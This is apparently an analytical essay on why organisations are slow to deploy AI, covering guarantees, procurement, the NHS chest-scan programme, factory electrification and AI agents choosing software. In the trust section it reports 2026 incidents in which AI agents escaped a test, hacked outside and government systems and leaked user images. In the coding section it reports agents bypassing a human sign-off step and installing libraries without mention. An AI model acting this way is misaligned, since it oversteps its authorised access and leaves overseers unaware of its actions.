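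A guarantee is worth only as much as the seller's ability to pay. A new company with nothing to lose might promise every customer $200,000 and close when the claims arrived. Buyer and seller also have to agree on what counts as a failure, which is hard when the work has no clear right answer. Money also can't make up for some failures, such as one that kills a patient.

Insurance solves the problem of sellers who can't pay, but an insurer needs a record of past losses to set a price. It can gather one faster than any single customer, because it sees claims from many customers. AI could speed up the analysis of those claims, but it could not supply claims that haven't happened yet. Insurers also count on their customers' losses being mostly unrelated, but if a thousand firms use the same flawed model, they may all claim in the same week.

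Outside audits may benefit more from AI, which could run far more tests than a human team. Auditors can also report what a seller might prefer to leave out. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes a finding by Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI, that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a US Department of Education website. OpenAI has not confirmed this. Auditors still need access to the product and independence from its maker, which more computing power does not provide.

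For most buyers, the quickest evidence is the experience of similar customers. The difference between Michigan and Emory shows that such evidence needs adjusting, and privacy rules can make it hard to collect. Wong and colleagues avoided the privacy problem by analysing each site's records separately and combining only the results. AI could repeat this at hundreds of hospitals for every new version of a tool, and help each hospital find the others most like it. But some buyer has to go first, and every buyer would rather learn from another's mistakes. Sellers can reduce the risk of going first by offering free trials and guarantees.

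### What buyers say about trust

Business buyers appear to trust AI companies more than they trust AI to work alone. The technology chiefs in Andreessen Horowitz's survey said their trust in companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic had grown significantly over two years. Of those surveyed, 65% preferred established vendors, partly out of trust and partly because buying from them was easier.

Trust in AI agents was much more limited. In a Harvard Business Review survey that Fortune (2025) described in December, 43% of respondents trusted agents only with limited or routine tasks, and 39% restricted them to supervised or less important work. Nearly two-thirds of respondents to McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* named security and risk as a barrier to using agents more widely, more than named any other barrier.

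Spending records also led economists at Ramp, a corporate payment card company, to conclude that employees still start and supervise most of the work AI does. They reasoned that agents working alone would keep going at weekends. But Sunday's share of the week's AI use fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, almost the same as its share of ordinary card transactions, according to Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026). Firms might keep employees involved because they do not trust the agents, or because they have not found enough work for agents to do alone.

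Some of the caution comes from experience. Sinch, which sells communications software, surveyed 2,527 senior decision makers. University of Georgia's *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents* reports that 74% of the organisations had withdrawn or shut down an AI agent that dealt with customers. The most common trigger was the exposure of customers' data, and in 16% of cases the organisation could not work out what had gone wrong. Among organisations with the most developed controls, 81% had withdrawn or shut down an agent, perhaps because they notice more problems.

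Companies that sell ways to manage AI may have an interest in reporting that it needs managing. But even if Sinch's figure is much too high, withdrawals matter for the deployment lag, because an organisation that withdraws an agent has to repeat part of the decision and integration stages. AvePoint, a data-security company, may have a similar interest. Its survey of 750 business leaders features in Sivesind's *Your Organization's AI Trust Infrastructure Is Failing, Survey Says* (2026), which calls trust, rather than the ability of the models, the bottleneck on adoption.

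### Whether the 2026 incidents changed buying decisions

Events in 2026 gave buyers new reasons for caution. In July, OpenAI models in an internal test escaped onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's staff did not know for several days (Perrigo, *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, 2026). In September the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that OpenAI's agents had hacked a government health-data portal. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI приостановила обучение новых ИИ-моделей* (2026), this happened in June, and OpenAI discovered it in August but reported it only on 10 September. By 26 September OpenAI had warned more than 100 organisations about misbehaving agents (TechSpot, *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings*, 2026).

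These delays weaken any track record that depends on the seller to report its own failures. In July, a buyer looking into OpenAI's conduct could not have learned about the Australian incident, which was already a month old.

Even so, OpenAI did not clearly lose business customers. Each month Ramp calculates the share of American firms on its platform that pay each AI company. In July, nearly 40% paid OpenAI and nearly 44% paid Anthropic (Сизов, 2026, *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів*). In September, OpenAI's share rose by 1.12 percentage points to 40.6%, while Anthropic's rose by 0.25 points to 43.8%, according to Ramp's lead economist (Kharazian, *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3*).

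October is a better test, because the pause in training and many of the disclosures came in late September. OpenAI's share stayed at 40.6% in October, while Anthropic's rose to 44.8%. The incidents may have slowed OpenAI's growth, but a one-point difference in one month could easily have other causes, such as new models or prices. Anthropic was also not an obviously safer choice, since its own agents had broken into other companies' systems too.

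Firms' overall use of AI kept growing. Total spending on Ramp's platform rose by 1.65% in October to a new peak (Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*), while the average price of processing a given amount of text fell by 21%, which implies that firms processed about 29% more text than in September. Customer support accounted for 13.3% of firms' AI spending in October, up from 0.8% in June, according to Inc. Russia. The incidents evidently did not stop firms from expanding their use of AI in work that affects their customers.

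Buyers may have thought the incidents had little to do with the products they were buying. Anthropic said its agents had been running without the safeguards it adds before release, according to ITPro's *After OpenAI-Hugging Face, how do IT leaders need to change*. That distinction is reasonable, but it does not cover InfoCity's report that OpenAI's agents published 53 images belonging to ChatGPT users.

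Some buyers may have changed suppliers or plans in ways that these figures miss. PYMNTS's *Banks Bet on Open AI After OpenAI's Own Hack* (2026) appeared on 28 July, about a week after the news broke, which was too soon for many banks to have finished changing suppliers. Ramp counts a firm as an adopter in any month it pays for AI (Benaich, *AI adoption in 2026*, 2026), so a firm that took away its agents' permissions but kept its subscription would still count. Technology companies are also overrepresented among Ramp's customers, and Сизов notes that the data leave out large enterprises that manage their spending through other providers.

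The surveys by Andreessen Horowitz, Harvard Business Review and McKinsey were done before the attack on Hugging Face, so they cannot show whether trust fell afterwards. If the incidents lengthened anyone's deployment lag, they most likely did so for cautious organisations that were still deciding whether to buy. Payment records do not show postponed purchases.

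## Procurement and reorganisation inside the buyer

An organisation that trusts an AI product may still be a year away from using it routinely. Someone has to find the money, get the product through security and legal checks, sign a contract, connect the product to existing systems and change how people work. AI could do some of this work, but the rest of the delay comes from fixed waiting periods and the need to get people's agreement.

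### One purchase, step by step

The invented firm in the 24-month example spends 7 months on the decision and 5 on integration. Suppose it is an insurer that wants AI to draft replies to customers' claims. The purchase begins with a sponsor, a manager who wants the product enough to argue for it, and ends when the claims staff use it every day. The table splits these 12 months by cause of delay, again with invented figures.

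| Step | Work AI could do | Required wait | People agreeing or adapting | Total (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a sponsor and a use | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Budget | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Security and legal review | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Pilot | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Contract | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Connection to existing systems | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Training | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Changed work | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 2 |
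| All steps | 5 | 2 | 5 | 12 |

The budget step is mostly waiting, because this firm approves new spending only every two months. In the security and legal review, AI can read the seller's documents and draft the questions, but a named person has to accept the risk. The pilot, a small trial in real work, has to run long enough to produce evidence. Connecting the product to the claims database is mostly programming. The last step depends most on people, because managers have to decide who checks the drafts and who is responsible for a wrong one, and staff have to give up habits that have worked well for them.

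If AI did its share of the work ten times faster, the purchase would take 7.5 months instead of 12. If research and product development were also ten times faster, the whole lag would fall from 24 months to 8.7.

Small waits add up when several committees have to approve a purchase. If a committee meets once a month, a paper finished on a random day waits half a month on average. Four committees in a row add two months, even if AI writes each paper in a minute. Improving the papers could save more time than writing them faster, since a committee that sends one back with questions adds another month.

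### AI for chest scans in English hospitals

Real purchases are rarely documented in detail, but one by England's National Health Service (NHS) has been. In July 2023 the NHS launched a £21 million programme to bring AI for chest X-rays and CT scans to 66 of its 124 acute hospital trusts, the organisations that run its hospitals. The trusts bought the tools through 12 regional imaging networks. Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues (2025), in *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics*, studied ten of these networks, three of them in depth. They interviewed 51 people, observed 57 meetings and other activities, and read 166 documents.

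The buyers fell far behind schedule even though they had national funding and the support of national leaders, and could choose only from suppliers that already met the rules on medical devices, data protection and security.

| Milestone | Plan | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts | November 2023 | March, May and September 2024 in the three networks studied in depth |
| First use with patients | December 2023 | May 2024 at the earliest sites |
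| Trusts using the tools | All 66 | 24 by November 2024, 43 by June 2025 |

The first trusts started using the tools about 10 months after the programme's launch, and the median trust started between 16 and 23 months after it. After 23 months, about a third of the trusts were still not using the tools. In the three networks studied in depth, contracts came four to ten months late, and individual sites then needed another two to nine months to start using the tools.

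Some of the delay came from paperwork that AI could help with. Each network received between four and nine bids, and panel members complained of too many documents, some excessively technical. Some members doubted they knew enough about AI to tell the bids apart. Suppliers had done little to adapt their bids to local computer systems, so the diagrams of how a tool would connect did not match what the hospitals had. An AI assistant could summarise the bids for the panel, and suppliers could use AI to tailor them to local systems.

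But making paperwork easier to produce can also increase the amount of it. Sixteen suppliers bid across the networks in the study and only two won. Every network received queries from losing suppliers, including accusations of bias and legal challenges. AI would let each supplier write a longer bid and, if it lost, a more thorough complaint, much as it let applicants on Freelancer.com send more proposals. The panels would then need AI to keep up with the extra material.

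Other delays came from the number of people who had to agree. The networks chose the tools but had no authority to sign contracts for the trusts. Some networks appointed a lead trust to sign first, while others left every trust to complete its own contract, and these arrangements added several weeks. Each trust also had its own safety and data-protection procedures, and many would not or could not accept forms in another trust's format. AI could quickly copy the same answers into dozens of forms, but officials at each trust would still have to approve them.

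Some trusts held approval meetings infrequently, which added delays. At one trust, the clinical safety officer joined an extended project meeting to go through the list of hazards, which sped up approval without any new technology. Organisations could probably shorten many required waits whenever they wanted to.

Connecting the tools to hospital systems was closer to pure skilled work. Trusts used different software to store and report scans, so engineers often had to repeat the connection at each one. One network had already standardised its systems and avoided the repetition. Another used the programme to move its trusts onto a common system, which delayed the AI tools but may speed up the next purchase. An AI that programs well could build the separate connections cheaply enough that standardising would matter less.

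Overwork among staff also slowed the purchase, especially in winter, even though the NHS wanted AI partly to relieve it. People told Ramsay and colleagues that a dedicated project manager made an important difference. AI could do much of that job, including arranging meetings and chasing deadlines, though it would also need information about whom to ask at each hospital.

Even at the trusts that were using the tools, radiologists' work had changed less than one might expect. They had to assess each scan themselves before looking at the AI's assessment, and their own took precedence. The AI could move urgent scans up the queue and offer a second look, but this rule prevented it from replacing the first reading. Some senior clinicians worried about who would be accountable if the AI missed a condition, and the training did not address this.

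Ramsay and colleagues did not measure how many months each cause added, so their study cannot show how much of the delay AI would remove. Krueger could point to the bids, forms and connections as skilled work that AI could do. Narayanan and Kapoor could point out that even this funded programme with willing leaders needed the consent of dozens of separate organisations.

### Legal waits and a one-dollar purchase

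Public buyers also have to observe minimum waiting periods, although these are shorter than their reputation suggests. Under the UK's *Procurement Act 2023*, suppliers normally have at least 25 days to bid if they can submit electronically and receive all the documents at once. The minimum rises to 35 days if neither condition holds, and falls to 10 in urgent cases or when the buyer has given suitable advance notice. After announcing the winner, the buyer must wait at least eight working days before signing, according to the UK government's guidance on the Act.

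A simple electronic tender therefore requires about five weeks of waiting. If suppliers must first ask to take part, that usually adds another 25 days and can bring the wait to about two months. These rules took effect in February 2025, after the NHS tenders, but they give a sense of scale. The three networks took 8 to 14 months from the programme's launch to a contract, so even two months of legal waiting would have been a small part of that time. Legal minimums would account for most of the delay only after AI had made the rest of the process much faster.

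Governments could also shorten the minimum periods for preparing bids. The UK government's *Guidance* (2024) on time periods says that these minimums give suppliers reasonable time to prepare and keep the country within its international obligations. If AI lets suppliers prepare a bid in a day, the case for giving them 25 days weakens. The international obligations would be harder to change, because other governments would have to agree.

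The wait of eight working days gives losing suppliers time to object, and it can become much longer. A legal challenge within that period automatically suspends the contract, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke. If an AI lawyer helped every losing supplier file a challenge in time, public purchases could take considerably longer.

Governments can also buy AI quickly when they choose to. On 6 August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for the US government, announced that federal agencies could buy ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 each for a year (GSA, 2025). A day earlier, news came that ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude had joined the Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of contracts that agencies can use, according to GovExec's *OpenAI to give federal agencies ChatGPT access at $1 per year* (2025).

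OpenAI made this purchase easy mainly by charging almost nothing. The Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT* quotes a GSA spokesperson who put the previous price at $191 per user a year. At that price, an agency with 5,000 users would have had to justify spending $955,000 instead of a dollar. GSA's central agreement also saved each agency from negotiating its own terms, and neither the agreement nor the discount required AI to persuade anyone.

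The deal postponed the budget decision until agencies had used the product and could judge its price from experience. GSA later announced a 27-month agreement, due to begin on 1 October 2026, that charges agencies for what they use at a 50% discount. Letting agencies try the product first resembles Krueger's idea of free trials, and it can shorten the decision stage for any seller that can afford to wait for payment.

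GSA's $1 ChatGPT deal does less for integration than for access. MeriTalk's *GSA OneGov Lines Up $1 Pricing on ChatGPT for Feds* reports that the deal included training for federal employees, so GSA and OpenAI evidently expected them to need help. The deal shows how quickly a government can provide access, but it is weak evidence of how quickly its employees can change their work.

### What factories had to change

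Firms can take decades to reorganise work around a new technology after buying it. The economist Paul David used the electrification of American factories to explain why computers had been slow to raise productivity. In 1900, nearly two decades after Edison's first central generating stations, electric motors still provided less than 5% of factories' mechanical drive. According to David (1990), they took roughly another two decades to reach half.

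In a typical steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to the machines. At first, many owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and left the rest alone. Later they gave each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) traces the shift to the final arrangement, in which every machine had its own motor.

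With individual motors, owners could redesign the whole factory. They could arrange machines in the order of production instead of lining them up with a shaft. They could put up lighter, single-storey buildings because the walls no longer had to support heavy equipment overhead. They could also stop one section without stopping the rest.

David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, found that American manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Over that same decade, electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50% to nearly 80%.

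Owners had good reason to wait because their old factories still worked. Suppose an old factory costs $100,000 a year to run. A new electric one would cost $80,000 a year to run, plus $30,000 a year for the building. The owner keeps the old factory, because $100,000 is less than $110,000. When the old factory wears out, the owner has to pay for a new building anyway, and the electric design becomes the better choice.

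If a new factory had cost only $15,000 a year to build, replacing the old one would have paid off immediately. AI could have a similar effect on office computer systems, because much of the cost of replacing them is skilled labour. An insurer that keeps a 30-year-old claims database because programmers would take years to build a new one might replace it much sooner if AI did the programming. This reasoning applies less to factories, where design is only part of the cost and the buyer must still pay for materials.

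Expertise was scarce too. Owners had to work out the details for many kinds of factory in many places, which required what David called "a cadre of experienced factory architects and electrical engineers" (quoted in Pethokoukis, 2023, *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*). Krueger's AI workforce would have helped, since one AI engineer's lessons from a textile mill could have reached every other AI engineer at once.

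Electrification also depended on changes outside the factory. Power prices fell substantially after 1914–1917, partly because political changes let utilities build large regional networks. After mass immigration from Europe ended, hourly industrial pay rose 50 to 70% relative to prices within a decade, and David and Wright think this helped produce the surge in productivity. The 40-year delay is therefore a poor estimate of how long reorganisation takes by itself.

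Offices should be able to reorganise around AI faster than factories did around electricity, because they don't need new buildings. But they can still repeat the mistake of early factory owners, who replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the old drive shafts. The insurer would be making the same mistake if it let AI draft its letters but sent every draft through the same three approvals as before. The NHS made a similar choice about chest scans for safety reasons, and that rule limits how much time AI can save.

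### Why some firms get past a pilot

Firms that already measure their performance seem better placed to use AI. *More than just plug and play* (Coyle, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared British firms' management scores in 2020 with their use of AI in 2023. The scores ran from 0 to 1 and covered how firms improved their processes, tracked performance, set targets, and hired and promoted people. The main analysis included 1,292 firms that either used AI or considered it relevant but had not tried it.

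Poquiz and Nguyen (2026) found in *Why AI is not just ‘plug and play’ for businesses* that better-managed firms were more likely to use AI, after allowing for their size, age, industry, region and productivity. Before those adjustments, use was about 10 percentage points higher in the best-managed tenth of firms than in the worst-managed tenth. Tracking performance and setting targets mattered most. Management scores had no such link with the use of robots, specialised software or specialised equipment, and their link with cloud computing was less than half as strong as their link with AI.

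One plausible explanation is that AI's results vary and someone has to judge them. An insurer that already measures how long each claim takes can tell within weeks whether AI is helping, while one that has never measured this may have only opinions to go on when its pilot ends. Poquiz and Nguyen add that targets can help departments agree on who does what, and by when.

Firms that used AI had a modestly higher average management score than those that did not (0.610 compared with 0.586), a gap of about a seventh of a standard deviation. Management was measured three years earlier, so AI is unlikely to have improved the scores, but an ambitious chief executive could have caused both good management and early use of AI. Robots and specialised software are also older technologies, so the contrast with them may fade as AI matures.

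If the link is causal, AI could itself remove part of the obstacle. An AI consultant could do the skilled work of setting up a firm's performance measures, but managers would still have to act on the numbers. Coyle and colleagues also found that firms with several sites were more likely to use AI if they let individual sites decide on new products. Head office has to be willing to give up that control.

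The same survey gives a rough measure of how many pilots had not led to use. In 2023, 8.6% of firms used AI in their work, while 9.2% had tested it or were still testing it without using it. For cloud computing, the figures were 75.1% and 5.3%. Having technical foundations such as cloud computing evidently wasn't enough, because 93% of the firms that used AI also used cloud computing, but only 11% of those that used cloud computing also used AI. 2023 was early in AI's adoption, and many firms that were testing it then may use it now.

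A pilot can also lead to a purchase that few employees use. *Understanding AI Adoption in Organizations* (Yalcinkaya and Bidwell, 2026) reviewed 197 scholarly articles and concluded that use depends on how firms redesign jobs and processes, and on whether employees accept the changes. It cites a 2025 McKinsey survey in which 88% of organisations regularly used AI in at least one part of the business, though most were still experimenting.

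Yalcinkaya and Bidwell rank fear of losing one's job as the second most important personal barrier, after lack of trust. This fear is a problem for Krueger's AI consultant, which would have to learn the business from its staff. Employees who expect the consultant to replace them have little reason to explain how they do their work, and they may remain unhelpful even if a manager orders them to cooperate.

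MIT Sloan (2026) describes a healthcare organisation that has moved well beyond pilots and has 141 AI tools in use. The researchers concluded that the difference between success and failure was support for the people experimenting with AI, not the technology. This is only one organisation, and if its teams had similar technology, technology could hardly explain why their results differed. Better models might still have prevented some of the failures, as Patel would expect, having blamed weak models for much of the slow spread of AI.

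### Engineers sent to customers

AI companies have responded by sending people to install AI in other firms. In May 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each announced a venture to do this. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic partner with private equity* (2026) put Anthropic's at $1.5 billion, with investors including Blackstone and Goldman Sachs. OpenAI's, the OpenAI Deployment Company, started with more than $4 billion and an agreement to buy Tomoro, a consulting firm with about 150 engineers and deployment specialists, according to OpenAI (2026). In July the Deployment Company agreed to buy a second firm, Northslope (Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope*, 2026), which would bring its total to hundreds of engineers.

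The engineers' work covers much of the second half of the purchase sequence. OpenAI says a typical project starts with a study of where AI could create the most value. The customer's leaders and the engineers then choose a few processes, and the engineers build a system, test it and connect it to the customer's data and controls. Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (2026) gives the example of a group of doctors' practices, where engineers would meet clinicians to learn how they spend their time. Anthropic aims its venture at mid-sized companies that lack the staff to do this work themselves.

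The choice of investors may also help secure buyers' consent. Private equity firms own or control many companies, and OpenAI says its investment and consulting partners sponsor more than 2,000 businesses. An owner can approve a budget and tell managers to make time for the engineers, but it has less power over whether employees change their habits.

*Anthropic takes shot at consulting industry in joint venture with Wall Street* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes Anthropic's venture as a direct competitor to the largest consulting firms. Some consultancies have joined such ventures instead. McKinsey is an investor in OpenAI's venture, so it stands to profit from the problem of unfinished pilots, and its surveys supply many of the figures on that problem.

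These ventures could mean that deployment will keep needing human labour. OpenAI and Anthropic have some of the best AI and strong reasons to automate their own work, yet they are paying for hundreds of engineers. OpenAI's Brad Lightcap says customers need help "going from pilot to production" (The Next Web, *OpenAI launches $4bn Deployment Company with TPG, Advent, Bain, and Brookfield*, 2026). Presumably a chatbot can't provide that help, or OpenAI would sell customers one for the purpose.

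The ventures also fit Krueger's argument that expert help removes friction but is scarce. But a company whose AI could not yet do the whole job would also hire people now and replace them later, so the hiring does not show which explanation is right. Much of the job is programming and testing, which AI already does well. Better evidence would be whether each engineer completes more projects every year, and whether customers can eventually manage without one.

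A rough calculation suggests how scarce these engineers are. Suppose 150 of them work in teams of four and each project takes three months. They can finish about 150 projects a year, so reaching 2,000 businesses once would take more than 13 years. If AI let one engineer do the work of a team, the 150 engineers could finish about 600 projects a year and reach all 2,000 businesses in a little over three years.

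In that example, AI cuts the queue by three-quarters even though each project still takes three months. Shortening each project would be harder, because the customer's staff have to explain their work, test the system and learn to use it. The NHS radiologists had little time for these tasks, and a faster engineer would not have changed that.

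## Ways around the decision maker

AI can sometimes spread without approval from the people inside an organisation who would normally have to agree. An employee can open a chatbot without telling anyone, a new company can take customers from one that hesitates, and a firm can let an AI system do some of its buying. AI developers can use their own systems first, and lobbyists can try to change the rules that give officials a veto.

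These routes usually postpone the human decision or move it to someone else, and rarely remove it. A new decision maker may be faster or slower than the old one.

| Route | What happens to the human decision | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Employees use AI without approval | Moves to the employee, while the organisation's own decision waits | Liability, no access to the organisation's systems |
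| New firms replace slow ones | Moves from the old firm's managers to its customers | Licences, time needed to grow |
| AI buys or advises | Moves to whoever sets the AI's budget and rules, and can disappear for small choices | Errors, conflicts of interest |
| Developers use their own AI | Stays with the developer | Outsiders must still accept the results |
| Lobbyists change the rules | Moves to legislators and regulators | Opponents, slow legislation |

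### Employees who do not ask

Many professionals use AI whether or not their employers have bought it. AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. The group argues that doctors mostly adopted AI without going through their institutions, and that people often use it against company policy.

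Both figures combine approved and unapproved use, so a doctor whose hospital pays for ChatGPT counts the same as one who uses it secretly. Both studies date from about 2024, so use is probably higher now.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply in AI as Normal Technology that most tasks are mundane even in high-risk professions. They cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but that majority includes those who use it to transcribe dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023.

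The gap between 76% and 12% probably comes from the questions, since "clinical decision-making" could cover anything from looking up a dose to choosing a treatment. The two sides also describe much the same behaviour. A doctor on the AI Futures team says that he and a growing number of colleagues type in a treatment plan and ask whether the AI sees a problem. Narayanan and Kapoor consider such second opinions sensible, since even unreliable AI can help people catch errors. They doubt that doctors will hand over the decision, because malpractice liability, professional codes and medical-device rules discourage it.

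Skipping approval can save a lot of time on tasks that one person controls. In the invented insurer's purchase, training and changes to daily work took 3 of the 12 months. A claims handler who pastes letters into a public chatbot needs at most those 3 months, which cuts the handler's lag from 24 months to 15 or less. But the insurer wanted a system connected to its claims database, and it has not begun that purchase when the handler starts using the chatbot. Pasting customers' letters into an outside service may also break privacy rules, which is one reason the insurer has a review.

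Unapproved use could speed up the insurer's own decision if managers found that half the staff already relied on the tool, or delay it if they found out through a leak. Lawyers have already faced similar exposure. AI Futures notes that their use of ChatGPT tends to become public when they cite cases that do not exist. Because the lawyer answers for the mistake, liability gives people good reason to check AI's work, but it does not stop them from using it quietly.

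Patients can go around doctors in the same way. AI Futures quotes a popular Reddit post that calls ChatGPT "a shockingly good doctor". Patients can get advice from an AI without anyone's consent, but medical licensing usually still requires them to see a professional for a prescription or a scan.

### New firms and old firms' customers

If customers leave slow firms for faster rivals, as Crampton suggests in *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement*, the slow firms' managers lose their power to delay AI. Suppose that 5 firms out of 100 use AI well and that each sells 20 times as much as an ordinary firm. They hold

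(5 × 20) ÷ (5 × 20 + 95) ≈ 51%

of the market, while a survey that counts firms reports 5%.

Crampton gives the example of Aella, who uses Claude to make charts that he thinks are better than anything from Stats NZ, New Zealand's statistics agency. This illustrates how much one person can now do, but it is a poor example of displacement, because a national statistics agency doesn't close when someone else makes better charts.

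Even a successful entrant needs time to grow. One that starts with 1% of a market and doubles its share every year takes 5.6 years to reach 50%. If it doubles every six months, it takes 2.8 years, still longer than the invented firm's 24-month lag. Displacement therefore shortens the wait only in industries where existing firms would otherwise take many years to adopt AI. The threat of displacement may work sooner, by frightening managers into a decision.

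The evidence on AI-based entrants is mixed. AI Futures cites Cursor, a code editor built around AI, which claims a million daily users. Programmers can often try such a tool on their own, so Cursor could grow without every employer's approval. But AI has made it much cheaper to start a software business without making customers easier to find. After coding agents spread, the number of new iPhone apps rose sharply, but each month's new apps together received no more ratings than before.

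Outside software, entrants face more of the obstacles that slow existing firms. A new bank or hospital needs a licence, and regulators may examine an unfamiliar business more closely than an old one. Krier draws a similar lesson from India's drug makers, writing in *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* that "routing around bottlenecks is itself a deployment problem".

### Letting AI do the buying

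When a firm lets AI buy for it, people usually make the decision earlier and in more general terms. Anthropic's *Project Deal* tested this for a week in a marketplace where Claude bought, sold and negotiated for the company's San Francisco staff. According to ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI‑agent marketplace* (2026), 69 employees took part, each with $100. Claude first interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell, their target prices and how they wanted it to negotiate.

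Deciding in advance could save a lot of time in a firm that buys often. Suppose the insurer takes seven months to agree on a budget and rules for an AI buyer, which then approves each product in a day. The first product arrives no sooner than before, but later products that fall within the rules don't have to wait seven months for a decision. An expensive or risky product would probably fall outside the rules and go back to the managers.

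*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) points out that AI can bargain with suppliers whom a firm could not afford to deal with one by one. But systematic errors spread across contracts as gains do. An AI negotiator can lose its firm money by accepting a bad deal, and it can also cause delay, which would lengthen the deployment lag instead of shortening it.

Sellers who use AI to write their pitches may have an advantage with AI buyers. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) gave five language models two descriptions of the same item, one by a person and one by a language model, and asked which item to choose. The table shows how often the models and a small group of human judges preferred GPT-4's version.

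| Item | Language models | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer products | 89% | 36% |
| Scientific papers | 78% | 61% |
| Films | 70% | 58% |

The comparison with people is weak because there were only 13 human judges, all research assistants. The models were also old by 2026. When the older GPT-3.5 wrote the descriptions, models and people chose the films it described at almost the same rate. Yu (2025) adds in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems* that nobody told the models who had written what, so their preference may have little to do with recognising an AI author.

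*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed the data and found no clear sign that models favour their own writing most of all. Models chose their own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than expected, and the margin of error includes zero. The test would almost certainly have detected a preference of 5 points. A seller therefore may not need a separate pitch for each brand of AI buyer.

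Żatuchin also found that the order of the two descriptions often mattered more than their content. In the median run that recorded it, order alone decided the choice for 40% of the items.

Shopping agents have similar quirks. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) asked AI models to choose one of eight products in a mock online shop. Claude Sonnet 4 picked one fitness watch 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash picked it about 25% of the time. All three favoured products in the top row, and telling a model to ignore position made no significant difference. An update to Gemini 2.5 Flash moved its preference from the bottom row to the top and shifted sales between products.

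A product's market share rose by 2.5 to 6 percentage points on average when another AI rewrote the product's description to appeal to these agents. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) also found that prices, ratings and psychological nudges substantially changed what shopping agents chose.

The experiments by Laurito and colleagues and by Allouah and colleagues had the models choose between items, much as Salvi and colleagues steered shoppers between e-books. The results therefore show which seller wins, but cannot show whether an AI buyer would purchase sooner than a person. They do give managers a reason to keep approving large purchases themselves, since few would let an AI choose a hospital's record system if moving a product to the top row might change the answer.

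### What coding agents install

Programming provides more direct evidence, because coding agents can choose software tools and install them. Ong and Vikati (2026), in *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, gave Claude Code 2,430 requests that named no tool, such as "i need a database, what should i use". In the 2,073 responses with a clear choice, the agent strongly favoured certain tools, choosing Stripe for payments 91% of the time and GitHub Actions for automatically testing and releasing code 94% of the time.

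However, its most common answer was to write the feature itself, in 12% of cases. Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses* repeated the exercise with Claude Fable 5 in 2026, and the share rose to 21.4%. Fable wrote its own code for caching (storing results so that a program doesn't have to compute them again) 57% of the time, while an older model never did.

Writing a feature instead of buying one leaves no supplier to vet and no contract to sign, though in some cases it only postpones the purchase. About a third of Fable's custom features included a reference to a commercial product or other tool that could replace them later, and every custom cache included a reference to Redis.

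In one test, Claude passed over Supabase, a database and login service, because only a person could open an account and create the access keys. Instead of waiting for someone to do this, it wrote its own login code, which needed no human sign-off, and left room to add Supabase later.

Delegated choices can also displace an established supplier quickly. LaunchDarkly sells feature flags, which let a company switch parts of its software on and off. In February it was the first choice in 17 of the 80 responses about feature flags, but Fable never chose it first. The outside supplier Fable chose most often was PostHog, which had been the first choice only three times in February. This shift didn't require any customer to decide to leave LaunchDarkly, and its existing customers may well stay.

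Amplifying sells similar tests to software companies, so it has an interest in making the agents' choices look important. The tests also used new projects, where no existing system limited the options. An agent would have much less freedom at a large company with software built up over 20 years. Claude itself identified the choices in Ong and Vikati's data. When they checked 50 of the custom features by hand, about 80% were genuine.

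Sometimes the developer does not know there was a choice, so no human decides whether to adopt the software, at least for a while. *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (Lulla and Zhang, 2026) describes how an agent asked to add a login system may install an outside library, a package of ready-made code, without mentioning it. The developer may learn of it only when a security audit finds it.

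Companies can bring back the human decision by making the agent ask before it acts or by listing forbidden libraries. Lulla and Zhang have designed an experiment to test how well such controls work but have not reported results. Claude sometimes asked even without strict controls. Of the 357 responses in which Ong and Vikati could not identify a choice, 19% were requests for permission and 38% were questions about what the developer needed.

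Much of what agents add to real projects seems to be low-stakes. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2025) found that the new libraries agents added were mostly for testing and development, and described the pattern as conservative. A developer would often have added such a library without asking a committee, so letting the agent choose saves minutes or hours but does little to shorten the months an organisation takes to make a major purchase.

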